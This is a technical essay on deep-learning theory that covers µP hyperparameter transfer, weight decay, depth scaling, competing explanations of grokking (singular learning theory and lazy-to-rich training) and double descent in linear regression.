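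The theory also predicts that some parametrisations are equivalent on a computer with perfect precision. In practice, Adam adds a small constant, epsilon, to the number it divides each gradient by, so the weights barely move if the gradients become smaller than epsilon. Under the mean-field parametrisation, which is otherwise equivalent to µP, the gradients of the hidden weights shrink with the width $n$ like $n^{-1.5}$, so they are about 1,400 times smaller at a width of 16,384 than at 128. Everett and colleagues correctly predicted that this parametrisation would suffer most from epsilon. Once they had corrected the problem, equivalent parametrisations performed very similarly, as the theory predicted.

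The main experiments used a fixed number of training steps and no weight decay. Further experiments suggested that if larger models also train for longer, their learning rates probably have to fall faster as width increases.

### Weight decay changes the explanation

Kosson and colleagues tested µP in a more typical setting for language models, with the optimiser AdamW, which combines Adam with weight decay. They measured how much each training step changes a layer's output in proportion to its size:

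$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|} = r\,\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}$$

Here $W$ stands for the layer's weights, $Y$ for its outputs, and Δ for the change in one step. The alignment ratio $r$ is high if the changes in the weights line up with the layer's inputs better than the weights do. µP relies on the assumption that $r$ grows like $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the network's width. In a network 16 times as wide, $r$ would then be four times as large, so the relative change in the weights should be a quarter as large.

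At each step, AdamW multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, not the learning coefficient of SLT. The shrinkage and the gradient steps eventually balance, after which the relative change in the weights is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. µP divides η by 16 for the wider network. If you keep λ the same, the relative change becomes four times smaller, as µP prescribes. If you also multiply λ by 16 (independent weight decay), the relative change is the same at both widths.

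Several groups had found that learning rates transfer well only with independent weight decay, even though it cancels µP's scaling later in training. Kosson and colleagues replicated this with transformers of up to a billion parameters, and their measurements show why. Early in training, $r$ fell to about 1 at both widths. From then on, equal changes in the weights produced equal changes in the outputs at both widths, so the smaller changes that µP prescribes for the wider network were wrong for most of the run.

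The reason seems to be the batch size. In a training step, the output for each token changes because of both that token and the others in the batch. If the tokens are unrelated, the combined effect of the others is about $\sqrt{B/n}$ times the token's own effect, where $B$ is the number of tokens in the batch and $n$ is the width. With about a million tokens and a width of 2,048, this factor is about 23. In the infinite-width limit it is zero, because $n$ grows while $B$ stays fixed. µP's assumption holds only briefly at the start, while gradients for different tokens are strongly correlated.

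Kosson and colleagues conclude that µP acts mainly as a warm-up, a period of smaller updates at the start of training. In their experiments, an explicit exponential warm-up of the learning rate could give good transfer without µP's scaling, although it sometimes needed tuning. A longer linear warm-up did not work as well. Their convolutional networks on ImageNet did not need the extra warm-up.

These results challenge µP's explanation for learning-rate transfer more than its goal of making hidden representations change at the same rate at every width. Learning rates did transfer when representations changed this way. But most of the time weight decay kept the rates of change equal, which the infinite-width theory had not predicted.

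### Why does the best learning rate settle so early?

*Tensor Programs V* points out a puzzle about its method. The proxy must be wide enough that its best learning rate matches the target's, but its loss must still be clearly higher, or there would be no reason to train the target. The best learning rate must therefore converge at a much smaller width than the loss does.

In *μpscaling Small Models*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a relevant result that doesn't require the infinite-width limit. They start with a trained network and widen it by copying its units. If you copy each hidden unit in the running example 10,000 times and divide the outgoing weights by 10,000, the network still computes the same function. Ma and colleagues prove that it also follows exactly the same training path under SGD if you rescale the learning rates as µP prescribes. The wide network can therefore do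 everything the narrow one did at the transferred learning rate, but another learning rate might be better once the copies can differ. They also prove that hyperparameters transfer when you add a little noise to make the copies differ and then continue training.

Even where the best learning rate converges, as Hayou proved for certain linear networks, a narrow proxy may not be useful. For example, let $z$ be the logarithm of the learning rate, and suppose the loss at width $n$ is

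$$L_n(z) = L_\infty + \frac bn + \frac12\Big(z-\frac cn\Big)^2$$

The best $z$ is $c/n$, which goes to 0 as $n$ grows. If you use the narrow network's best learning rate on an infinitely wide network, the loss is $\tfrac12(c/n)^2$ higher than it needs to be. Suppose the narrow network's loss is $b/n = 0.5$ above the limit. If $c/n = 0.1$, the extra loss from not retuning is 0.005, so transfer works well. If $c/n = 1$, the extra loss is 0.5, which cancels the whole benefit of the larger network. The best learning rate converges in both cases, so you can't tell from a limit theorem which case you are in.

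*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from synthetic examples in which hyperparameters transfer in a weak sense but the transfer saves little computation. It conjectures that transfer is useful only when the important part of training happens in a few directions. Experiments with SGD and Adam seem to show such directions, which would explain why a narrow network can already have the right learning rate while the rest of its behaviour still changes with width. But this remains a conjecture about why training has such a structure, and it does not follow from the theory of tensor programs.

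Mathematicians have made more progress on how fast networks converge before training. The Master Theorem shows that a tensor program approaches its limit but gives no rate. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) proves that for random networks of width $n$ the error is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the width halves the bound. The error is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance you have to move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other.

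Their result covers plain networks, recurrent networks and some forms of attention. It requires activation functions with bounded slope, such as ReLU and tanh. But the constant depends on the architecture and the inputs, so we can't tell from the theorem whether 512 units are enough for the running example. The theorem also doesn't cover training in the feature-learning regime, where transfer takes place. In that regime, Vyas and colleagues found that the gap between a network's training loss and its estimated limit shrank at a rate that depended on the task, whereas the usual expansion around the limit predicts a rate of $1/n$ for every task.

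### Deeper networks

*Tensor Programs V* changed depth as well as width in the BERT experiments, but had only experimental support for changing depth. Transfer across depth worked for transformers that normalise the signal before each block and failed for those that normalise it afterwards. The best size for the initial weights also changed with depth.

In a residual network with $L$ blocks, Depth-µP multiplies each block's output by $1/\sqrt L$ before adding it to the signal. At initialisation, the $L$ contributions have random signs, so the size of their sum is about $\sqrt L \times 1/\sqrt L = 1$. Training then changes each block's contribution by about $1/L$. These changes can line up, so their sum is also about 1.

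Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, use this scaling to simplify the theory. Backpropagation reuses each weight matrix, which creates an extra term that remains during training even at infinite width. They prove that with one-layer blocks, this term contributes only about $1/L^2$ per block, or $1/L$ in total across $L$ blocks, so it disappears as the network gets deeper. You can then calculate the limit as if backpropagation used separate random matrices.

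One experiment tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks of width 128. It compared ordinary backpropagation with a version that replaced the initial weights used in backpropagation with an independent random copy. Under Depth-µP, the two loss curves nearly coincided even at moderate depth, but they did not without the depth scaling.

You could also multiply each block's result by $1/L$. The random contributions at initialisation would then add up to only $1/\sqrt L$, so a very deep network would initially pass its signal through almost unchanged. The theorem does not settle which multiplier is right for transformers, because their blocks have more than one layer. Yang, Yu and colleagues had already found problems with every scaling they considered for such blocks.

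### Does successful tuning explain generalisation?

µP passes the test of making a prediction in advance. Researchers derived its scaling on paper before anyone used it to tune billion-parameter models, and the prediction was about an intervention. Few other theories of deep learning have done as well on this test, even if the later work on weight decay shows that the original explanation was incomplete.

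But the prediction is mostly about fitting the training data. *Tensor Programs V* focuses on training loss and says the prediction carries over to test loss only where regularisation is not what limits performance. In Kosson and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, smaller changes per step gave the lowest training loss as the networks got wider, while larger changes gave the lowest loss on new images. The learning rate that fits the training set best can therefore generalise worse than another.

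Transfer could also succeed on random labels, where a good learning rate would only help a wider network memorise them faster.

The agreement between widths is more useful for explaining generalisation. If networks of width 512 and 5,000 make nearly the same predictions on new images, their test error can't depend much on the exact number of parameters. A theorist could explain the test error of both by analysing one infinitely wide network, but would still need to describe the features that network learns from real images.

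## Can either theory explain grokking?

Researchers have written down the features that networks learn on some small arithmetic tasks, which nobody can yet do for photographs. Networks also grok on these tasks, so we can compare each theory with what changes inside the network.

### A million steps of division

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in tables of operations. One table was for division modulo 97, where numbers start again at 0 after 96, as hours do on a clock, and $x/y$ is the number that gives $x$ when you multiply it by $y$. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

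Training accuracy became almost perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely rose above chance before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect. Test loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, then began to fall.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues measured how long networks took to reach 99% test accuracy on a table of permutations of five objects. When the training set contained 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point increased the median time by 40–50%, so removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose roughly together.

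Weight decay also more than halved the data needed, compared with most of the other changes tried. But the division run above used no weight decay, so networks can grok without it. The networks also failed to generalise on some tables. For $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, they memorised the training set but never generalised within the allowed number of steps, even with 95% of the table.

### The algorithm behind the jump

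Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and strong weight decay. Test accuracy approached 100% after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The first layer turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$. The later layers then combine them with the usual trigonometric identities, such as

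$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) - \sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

The score for each possible answer $c$ is approximately a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over a few frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer, and the cosines tend to cancel at other answers. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five were equally strong, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2. With frequency 1 alone, the two scores would be 1 and 0.998, which are hard to tell apart.

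Nanda and colleagues checked this by editing the network's output. Performance dropped to chance when they removed the five frequencies, but the loss fell by 70% when they removed everything else.

They could then look for the algorithm at earlier points in training. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use these frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it gradually built the algorithm while test loss stayed flat. The sudden improvement came between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. The jump in test accuracy therefore came at the end of a long and fairly smooth change.

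Other networks learn variants of this algorithm. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), plain networks with one hidden layer use about n/2 frequencies for addition modulo n, while one-layer transformers use far fewer.

A theory of grokking has to explain why the network can fit the training data in two ways, why it ends up with the general solution, why this happens so late, and what determines how long the delay lasts. Nanda and colleagues answer much of the first question for their network, but they say they have no general way to predict when grokking will occur.

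### Does the general solution have a lower λ?

SLT suggests an answer to the second question. When two solutions fit the data about equally well, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. Cullen and colleagues therefore describe grokking as a move from a memorising basin with a high LLC to a generalising basin with a low one.

They studied addition modulo a prime $p$ with a network simple enough to analyse on paper. Each of its $K$ hidden units squares its weighted sum:

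$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} v_j\,(w_j^\top x)^2$$

The input $x$ has $2p$ entries, two of which are 1 to mark the numbers being added, and the network has $p$ outputs. In the main experiment, $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, so the network had 162,816 parameters. The training set contained 40% of the 2,809 pairs, or about 1,124.

For the memorising stage, Cullen and colleagues assume that the hidden weights $w_j$ stay at their random starting values and only the output weights $v_j$ change. The model is then linear in those weights, and λ is half the number of independent directions. They conclude that λ lies between $p(2p-1)/2$ and $pK/2$.

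In the generalising stage, all the weights can change. Each unit has $2p$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the function unchanged, so one direction per unit has no effect. If the units are all distinct and have no special relations to each other, λ is half the number of remaining directions.

| Solution | Formula for λ | Value in the main experiment |
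|---|---|---|
| Memorising, hidden weights frozen | $p(2p-1)/2$ to $pK/2$ | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| Generalising, all units distinct | $K(3p-1)/2$ | 80,896 |

This is the wrong way round. According to these formulas, the memorising solution has the lower λ, by a factor of at least three.

Random hidden units almost surely produce 1,024 independent features on this task, so the memorising value should be at the top of its range. The generalising value is a little too high, because the formula also counts changes that only matter for inputs that never occur, such as an input with two first numbers. The network outputs 148,877 numbers across all 2,809 pairs, and λ at a smooth solution can be at most half that, about 74,400. These corrections are small, and the order is still the reverse of what Cullen and colleagues claim.

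However, this comparison is unfair. SLT compares regions of one parameter space, but the first formula counts only changes to the output weights, while the second counts changes to both layers. If all the weights of a memorising network can vary, the second formula's argument also applies to it. The formulas therefore do not establish that either solution is simpler. Any difference in simplicity would have to come from a special property of the general solution.

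Cullen and colleagues allow for this by calling 80,896 a generic reference value and noting that λ is lower if some units duplicate others. With fewer than about 343 effectively distinct units, the generalising value would fall below 27,136. Some redundancy seems plausible, since 44 of the 512 hidden neurons in Nanda and colleagues' transformer shared the frequency 14. But Cullen and colleagues found that the measured LLC at the end of training grows in proportion to $K$, and they take this as evidence that wide networks are not just narrow ones with spare units. If they are right, the number of distinct units would have to grow with the width while staying below about a third of it.

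Cullen and colleagues present this proportional growth as confirmation of the formula $K(3p-1)/2$, but the confirmation is weak because $pK/2$ also grows in proportion to $K$ and to $p$. The formulas differ by a factor of about three, but in the appendix the LLC estimates for a single trained network varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings. They therefore compare estimates only with others that use the same settings, and not with the formulas.

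The dataset is also very small for a theory about large $n$. With 1,124 examples and a λ of 80,896, the λ/n law would give the general solution an excess test loss of 72, while a network that always outputs zero has a loss of only 0.5.

### What the measured LLC shows

The measurements support the SLT account better than the formulas do. Cullen and colleagues trained 100 networks with different random seeds and estimated the LLC throughout training from the training data alone. While training accuracy stayed near 100%, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy climbed. The pattern was similar for other primes, widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay. Both they and Anish Lakkapragada, a statistics student at Yale, cite a 2023 project by Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob, which had already found that the LLC tracks generalisation on modular addition and that the LLC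 of generalising networks grows linearly with $p$.

So something about the loss surface changes during grokking, and you can detect it without any test data. But Cullen and colleagues also detected it with a simpler quantity, the trace of the matrix of second derivatives, which measures the average curvature of the loss. The trace moved closely with the LLC until grokking was over. After that, the LLC fell to a plateau while the curvature rose.

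The sampler settings may explain much of this agreement. Cullen and colleagues used $n\beta = 30$ and a pull of $\gamma = 5$ towards the trained weights. A direction with curvature $a$ then adds $\tfrac12\cdot 30a/(30a+5)$ to the estimate, by the formula given earlier. This is 0.43 for a curvature of 1 but only 0.03 for a curvature of 0.01, so the estimated LLC at these settings is largely a count of directions with noticeable curvature.

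The LLC might still be what matters, with curvature as a proxy for it. To show this, someone would have to change the LLC of one solution and predict the effect on grokking, as Wang and Murfet did for networks that classify brackets.

### SLT and the delay

Cullen and colleagues found that a higher learning rate made grokking less severe. They measure severity as the average gap between training and test accuracy over the whole run, for networks that eventually reach 95% test accuracy. Higher learning rates also coincided with a lower peak in the LLC. They interpret this as a preference for regions with a low LLC, but stress that they have not derived it from SLT. Nor do they use SLT to predict when the network moves between basins. A simpler interpretation is that a higher learning rate speeds everything up, so the network spends less of a fixed-length run with training accuracy well above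 test accuracy.

Lakkapragada tried to get the delay from the free energy in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. He borrowed an idea from chemistry, where the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. If $F_i$ is the free energy after memorising and $F_j$ the free energy after grokking, his hypothesis is

$$\text{delay} \;\propto\; e^{\beta_{\text{eff}}(F_i - F_j)}$$

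where $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ depends on settings such as the learning rate. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. When he plotted the logarithm of the delay against the change in free energy, the points scattered widely around a line with a negative slope. He calls this consistent with the hypothesis, but the formula as printed implies a positive slope. A second test, on the toy model that Chen and colleagues also used, gave slopes of either sign depending on how he detected the transitions, and he judged it inconclusive.

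The free energies of the two solutions may also be the wrong quantity to use in this law. In chemistry, the energy is the height of the barrier between two states. A ball can stay in a high valley for a long time if a high ridge separates it from a deeper one. Lakkapragada suggests estimating such barriers as a next step.

In a footnote, he mentions an experiment on sine waves in which a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower LLC than a linear model that generalised. The experiment compared two different models rather than basins within one network, but it is another reason to doubt that a low LLC reliably marks the general solution.

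### A lazy start

Research on wide networks suggests a different explanation. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network memorises its training data while it is still in the lazy regime, where its hidden representations barely change, and generalises later, once it has learned better features.

They worked this out for a small regression problem. The inputs are random vectors with $D$ entries, and the target $y = \tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$ depends on only one direction, β. The network has $N$ hidden units:

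$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \phi(w_i\cdot x), \qquad \phi(h) = h + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}h^2$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how lazy the network is. If $\alpha$ is large, a tiny change in the weights moves the output by 1, so the network can fit its training data before its features have changed. Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ so that the output initially changes at the same speed for any $\alpha$.

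The constant ε controls how well the initial features suit the target. At the start, the network learns linear functions far more easily than quadratic ones. Their strengths in the kernel are $1/D$ and about $1/D^2$, which differ by a factor of about 100 when $D = 100$. But the target is purely quadratic, so a lazy network uses the wrong kind of function to fit it.

The test loss shows what happens next. Let $\bar w$ be the average of the weight vectors $w_i$, and $M$ the average of the matrices $w_iw_i^\top$. Then

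$$\text{test loss} = \frac14\left(\frac{|\beta|^2 - \alpha\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Tr}M}{D}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{2D^2}\big\|\alpha\varepsilon M - \beta\beta^\top\big\|^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{D}|\bar w|^2$$

The last term comes from the linear part of the network. It grows early in training, as the network uses linear functions to fit the training examples, which raises the test loss. The middle term measures how poorly the weights line up with β. It falls much later, after 1,000–2,000 epochs in one run, and the test loss falls with it.

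This account also predicts how much data grokking needs. To learn this target, a network with fixed features needs on the order of $D^2$ examples, while one that learns features needs on the order of $D$. With 100 dimensions, that is about 10,000 examples compared with 100. Between these sizes, the network can generalise only by learning features, so it will grok if it learns them late. With enough data, training loss and test loss fall together. Power and colleagues had observed the same dependence on data for their arithmetic tables.

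### Changing the delay on purpose

Kumar and colleagues then tested whether they could control grokking.

| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Larger α | longer delay, and a higher final test loss |
| Small α | no delay |
| Initial features that suit the target better (larger ε) | shorter delay, but a higher final test loss |
| Much more training data | no delay |

The third result is surprising. Networks with worse initial features ended up with lower test loss, apparently because they had to learn good ones.

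Another experiment kept the inputs and α the same and changed only the labels. The labels were eigenvectors of the NTK at the start of training, taken in order from the easiest for a lazy network to the hardest. The network generalised immediately with the first eigenvector, grokked with the 70th and never generalised with the 100th. The theory had predicted such a middle range, where the initial features are too poor but there is still enough data to learn better ones.

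Changing α also removed grokking in networks that other researchers had used to demonstrate it. These included a network trained on MNIST with unusually large initial weights and the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which uses a different loss and an adaptive optimiser. Kumar and colleagues did not have to reduce the initial weights to remove grokking in these networks.

The effects of these interventions follow from the proposed mechanism, which makes them better evidence than a curve that moves together with test accuracy. The predictions are only qualitative, though. Kumar and colleagues give no formula for the length of the delay or the exact amount of data required, and they say grokking under adaptive optimisers remains poorly understood.

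They also only partly explain why the network ends up with the general solution. In their toy problem, lining up with β is an obvious way to reduce the remaining training loss, but a network that adds numbers could presumably learn many features that fit the training pairs. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes a partial answer. Researchers have proved that the solution based on circles has the largest possible margin for modular addition, and separate work has connected maximising the margin to grokking in similar networks.

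### How much of this comes from tensor programs?

The explanation of grokking as a shift from lazy training to feature learning owes very little to tensor programs, at least directly. Kumar and colleagues take the lazy regime from earlier work on kernels and do not use the Master Theorem. Their network for modular addition has only 100 hidden units. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) cites work by Yang for the lazy phase, but attributes the later change in features to Kumar and colleagues and to other groups, including one led by Kaifeng Lyu. Cullen and colleagues also cite Mohamad Amin Mohamadi and colleagues, who analysed modular addition in 2024. All of these accounts rely on the distinction between lazy training and feature learning, which existed before Yang and Hu made it precise for infinite width.

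Yang and Hu's theorem might seem to rule this explanation out, because a network in the kernel limit stays in the lazy regime for any fixed number of steps, so it can't grok in this way.

But a network in the feature-learning limit can still be very nearly lazy. Take the small linear network from the earlier section, in the limit where its hidden units learn. If you multiply its output by α and divide its learning rate by $\alpha^2$, two numbers still describe it, with $f = 2\alpha AB$. By the time it fits a target of 1 with small steps, its responsiveness to further training has grown by a factor of

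$$\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{\alpha^2}}$$

The increase is 41% for α = 1 and 0.5% for α = 10. The network with α = 10 behaves almost like a kernel method, even though its width is infinite and its parametrisation allows feature learning. Neither network can grok, because each has only one training example, but they show that the constant Kumar and colleagues varied has a well-defined role in the limit that tensor programs describe.

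A more direct test of tensor programs would be to train wider and wider networks on modular addition with the same α. The delay should settle at a fixed length under µP, but keep growing under a parametrisation that approaches the lazy regime.

### Small weights and efficient circuits

In several rival accounts, networks grok because their weights shrink. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, plotted loss against the overall size of the weights. Training loss is typically L-shaped, high for very small weights and low for all larger ones. Test loss is U-shaped, with a minimum at an intermediate size. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data while its test loss is still high, and generalises only when its weights have shrunk enough.

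This gives a rough estimate of the delay. With learning rate η and weight decay δ, weight decay alone needs about

$$t = \frac{\ln(R_0/R)}{\eta\delta}$$

steps to shrink them from size $R_0$ to size $R$. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, η = 0.001 and δ = 1, the weights halve in about 700 steps. With a tenth of the weight decay, this takes about 7,000. Nanda and colleagues did find that their networks took much longer to grok with less weight decay, and did not grok without any regularisation. Liu and colleagues were also able to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it on arithmetic tasks.

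Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed a related explanation in 2023. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, the network contains one circuit that memorises and another that generalises, and weight decay favours the second. Nanda and colleagues similarly say that the general algorithm in their own network needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

The main objection is that networks can grok while their weights grow, as Kumar and colleagues showed for addition modulo 23 using plain gradient descent without weight decay. They think earlier researchers saw a link with weight size because large initial weights make a network lazy. In their experiments, doubling the initial weights had about the same effect on laziness as multiplying the output by four. Weight decay might then help by pushing the network out of the lazy regime. This would reconcile most of the results, but *What Can Grokking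 Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear. It also cites Vimal Thilak and colleagues, who found that test performance can jump when training is unstable and the weights grow rapidly. Thilak and colleagues blamed adaptive optimisers for this instability, but Kumar and colleagues reply that the instabilities cannot be the general cause of grokking, because plain gradient descent also produces it.

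The role of small weights is harder for SLT to explain. In Bayesian terms, weight decay is part of the prior. In SLT, the effect of a smooth, positive prior stays bounded as $n$ grows, so it becomes minor compared with $\lambda\log n$. But with a fixed training set of about a thousand examples, the prior might well be the main reason the network reaches the general solution, and $\lambda$ would not reflect that.

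### Grokking without hidden layers

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in Gaussian processes and even in linear regression. They also found that adding irrelevant input dimensions can produce grokking on arithmetic tasks.

A linear model could grok if it has more features than training examples. Gradient descent on the training loss changes the weights only in directions that the training examples cover. In all other directions, the random initial weights remain and add errors on new inputs until weight decay removes them. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, the weight decay is 0.001 and the loss has a curvature of 1 in the directions that the examples cover. The training error in those directions shrinks by 1% per step, so the model fits its data within a few hundred steps. The initial weights in the other directions shrink by only 0.001%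 per step and take about 69,000 steps to halve. If the true function needs little weight in these directions, the model generalises long after it has fitted the training set.

Neither theory's account covers this case. A linear model has no features to learn, so it cannot move from lazy training to feature learning. All the solutions that fit the training data lie on one flat surface with the same LLC, so a difference in LLC cannot explain why the model moves along it. Miller and colleagues suggest that grokking may be possible in any model where both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. The free energy also combines error and complexity, but the relevant complexity in this example is the size of the weights.

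Grokking therefore probably has more than one cause. In each of these cases, the model fits its training data quickly while something else about it changes slowly. For neural networks, the best supported candidate for this slow change is feature learning.

| | SLT | Lazy training and feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| Why are there two solutions? | Takes them as given: several basins have almost zero training loss | The initial features can fit the training data, and so can better features learned later |
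| Why does the general one win? | It should have a lower LLC. The measured curves fit this, but the formulas do not show it | Learned features suit the target better. This is clear in the toy problem and less so for arithmetic |
| Why does it come late? | No answer; Cullen and colleagues leave this to the optimiser | A lazy network fits its training data before its features have changed much |
| What sets the delay? | No answer; Lakkapragada's test did not settle it | Output scale, initial weights, the fit between initial features and labels, and the amount of data, but without a formula for the time |

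## Can either theory explain double descent?

Unlike grokking, which happens during training, double descent usually appears as a model gets larger. Test error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back at least as far as Manfred Opper's work three decades earlier. Deep learning researchers mostly know it from *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), by Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, which named it.

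### Where the peak appears

In their cleanest experiment, Belkin and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The hidden layer kept its random initial weights, so training was linear regression on the hidden units' outputs (random features). When several sets of output weights fitted the data perfectly, they chose the one with the smallest norm. As the number of features grew, test error fell and then rose until, at 10,000 features, the model was no better than guessing. With more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. The limit with infinitely many features, a kernel method, did better than any finite number.

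They also trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. The peak came at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of example and class, which takes about 50 hidden units. By the same rule, the running example would peak at about 212 hidden units, so with 512 it is already past the threshold. The experiment is weakened by a change in the training procedure exactly where the curve turned. Below the threshold, each network started from the trained weights of a smaller one, but above it the weights started at random. A version with random starts throughout was much noisier but still showed the peak.

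*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found the peak in more modern networks and showed that it also appears as training time or the amount of data changes.

| What they varied | Networks and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Width | ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 | a peak with 5–20% wrong labels, only a plateau with correct ones |
| Width | ResNet18s on CIFAR-100, transformers for translation | a peak even with correct labels |
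| Training time | a large ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 20% wrong labels | test error falls, rises and falls again |
| Amount of data | transformers translating German into English | for some sizes, 18,000 training examples gave a higher test loss than 4,000 |

To predict where the peak falls, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. They expect the peak when this number is close to the size of the training set. The number depends on the labels and the length of training as well as the network. Wrong labels and data augmentation make a training set harder to fit, and both moved the peak towards larger networks. But Nakkiran and colleagues chose the cutoff for "almost no error" by hand, and they cannot predict how wide the peak will be.

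Peaks over training time were also less common than peaks over model size. They appeared only when the training data included wrong labels and the network was large enough to go well past the threshold. In medium-sized networks, test error fell and then rose in the ordinary U-shaped curve, while the smallest networks improved throughout training.

### The peak in linear regression

You can derive the peak exactly for linear regression. Suppose there are $n$ examples with $p$ inputs each, all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The answers are $y = \beta\cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $X$ be the matrix with one example per row, and let $\hat\beta$ be the least squares estimate of $\beta$. Because the inputs are independent with variance 1, the excess test error is the squared distance $\|\hat\beta-\beta\|^2$.

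If $p$ is below $n$, there is one best fit, and its error comes entirely from the noise ε in the training answers:

$$\hat\beta-\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon$$

The average squared length of this vector is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the diagonal entries of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$. For Gaussian inputs, each of these $p$ entries averages $1/(n-p-1)$.

If $p$ is above $n$, infinitely many $\hat\beta$ fit perfectly, and we take the smallest. The noise term has the same form with $n$ and $p$ swapped. There is now a bias as well, because the examples cover only $n$ of the $p$ directions and $\hat\beta$ is zero in all the others. On average this loses a share $1-n/p$ of $\|\beta\|^2$. Altogether,

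$$\text{excess test error} = \begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{p}{n-p-1} & \text{if } p \le n-2\\[2ex] \sigma^2\,\dfrac{n}{p-n-1} + \|\beta\|^2\Big(1-\dfrac np\Big) & \text{if } p\ge n+2\end{cases}$$

For 100 examples with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\|\beta\|^2 = 1$, this gives:

| Parameters | Variance | Bias | Excess error | Excess error with the best penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
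| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 110 | 11 | 0.09 | 11 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

Between 99 and 101 parameters, the expected error is infinite because the variance equals $\sigma^2\sum_i 1/s_i^2$. Here the $s_i$ are the nonzero singular values of $X$, which measure how much the training inputs vary in each direction. With 100 examples and 100 parameters, the smallest singular value is typically about 0.1, so the model has to multiply the noise in that direction by 10 to fit it exactly. With 200 parameters, the smallest is about 4, so the noise shrinks.

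The formula also explains how more data can hurt. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect by fixing the number of parameters. With 100 parameters, increasing the number of examples from 50 to 90 raises the excess error from 1.5 to 10.

A peak doesn't require wrong labels either. Suppose the answers depend equally on 1,000 inputs and contain no noise, but the model sees only 90 of those inputs. The other 910 then act as noise with a variance of 0.91, and with 100 examples the variance term is about 9. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' view that wrong labels stand in for anything the model cannot express.

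The linear example explains the peak better than it explains good generalisation. Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 1, and no model above the threshold in this example does better. The extra inputs are unrelated to each other, so a preference for small weights doesn't favour the right answer. On MNIST, adding random features brought the fit closer to the smoothest function that matches the digits, and smooth functions happen to suit digits. The second descent is only useful when the preference for small weights suits the data.

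### What removes the peak

The last column of the table has no peak, because it adds a penalty $\kappa\|\beta\|^2$ to the squared error on the training set (ridge regression), with κ chosen well. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020), Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues show that the best choice here is $\kappa = p\sigma^2/\|\beta\|^2$. The figures in the column use this value and an approximation for large $n$ and $p$.

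With 100 parameters, κ is 100, so in the direction with a singular value of 0.1 the model multiplies the noise by 0.001 instead of 10. Stopping training early has a similar effect. Gradient descent fits each direction at a speed proportional to $s_i^2$, so it fits this direction 10,000 times more slowly than one with a singular value of 10, and training can stop before the model fits the noise there.

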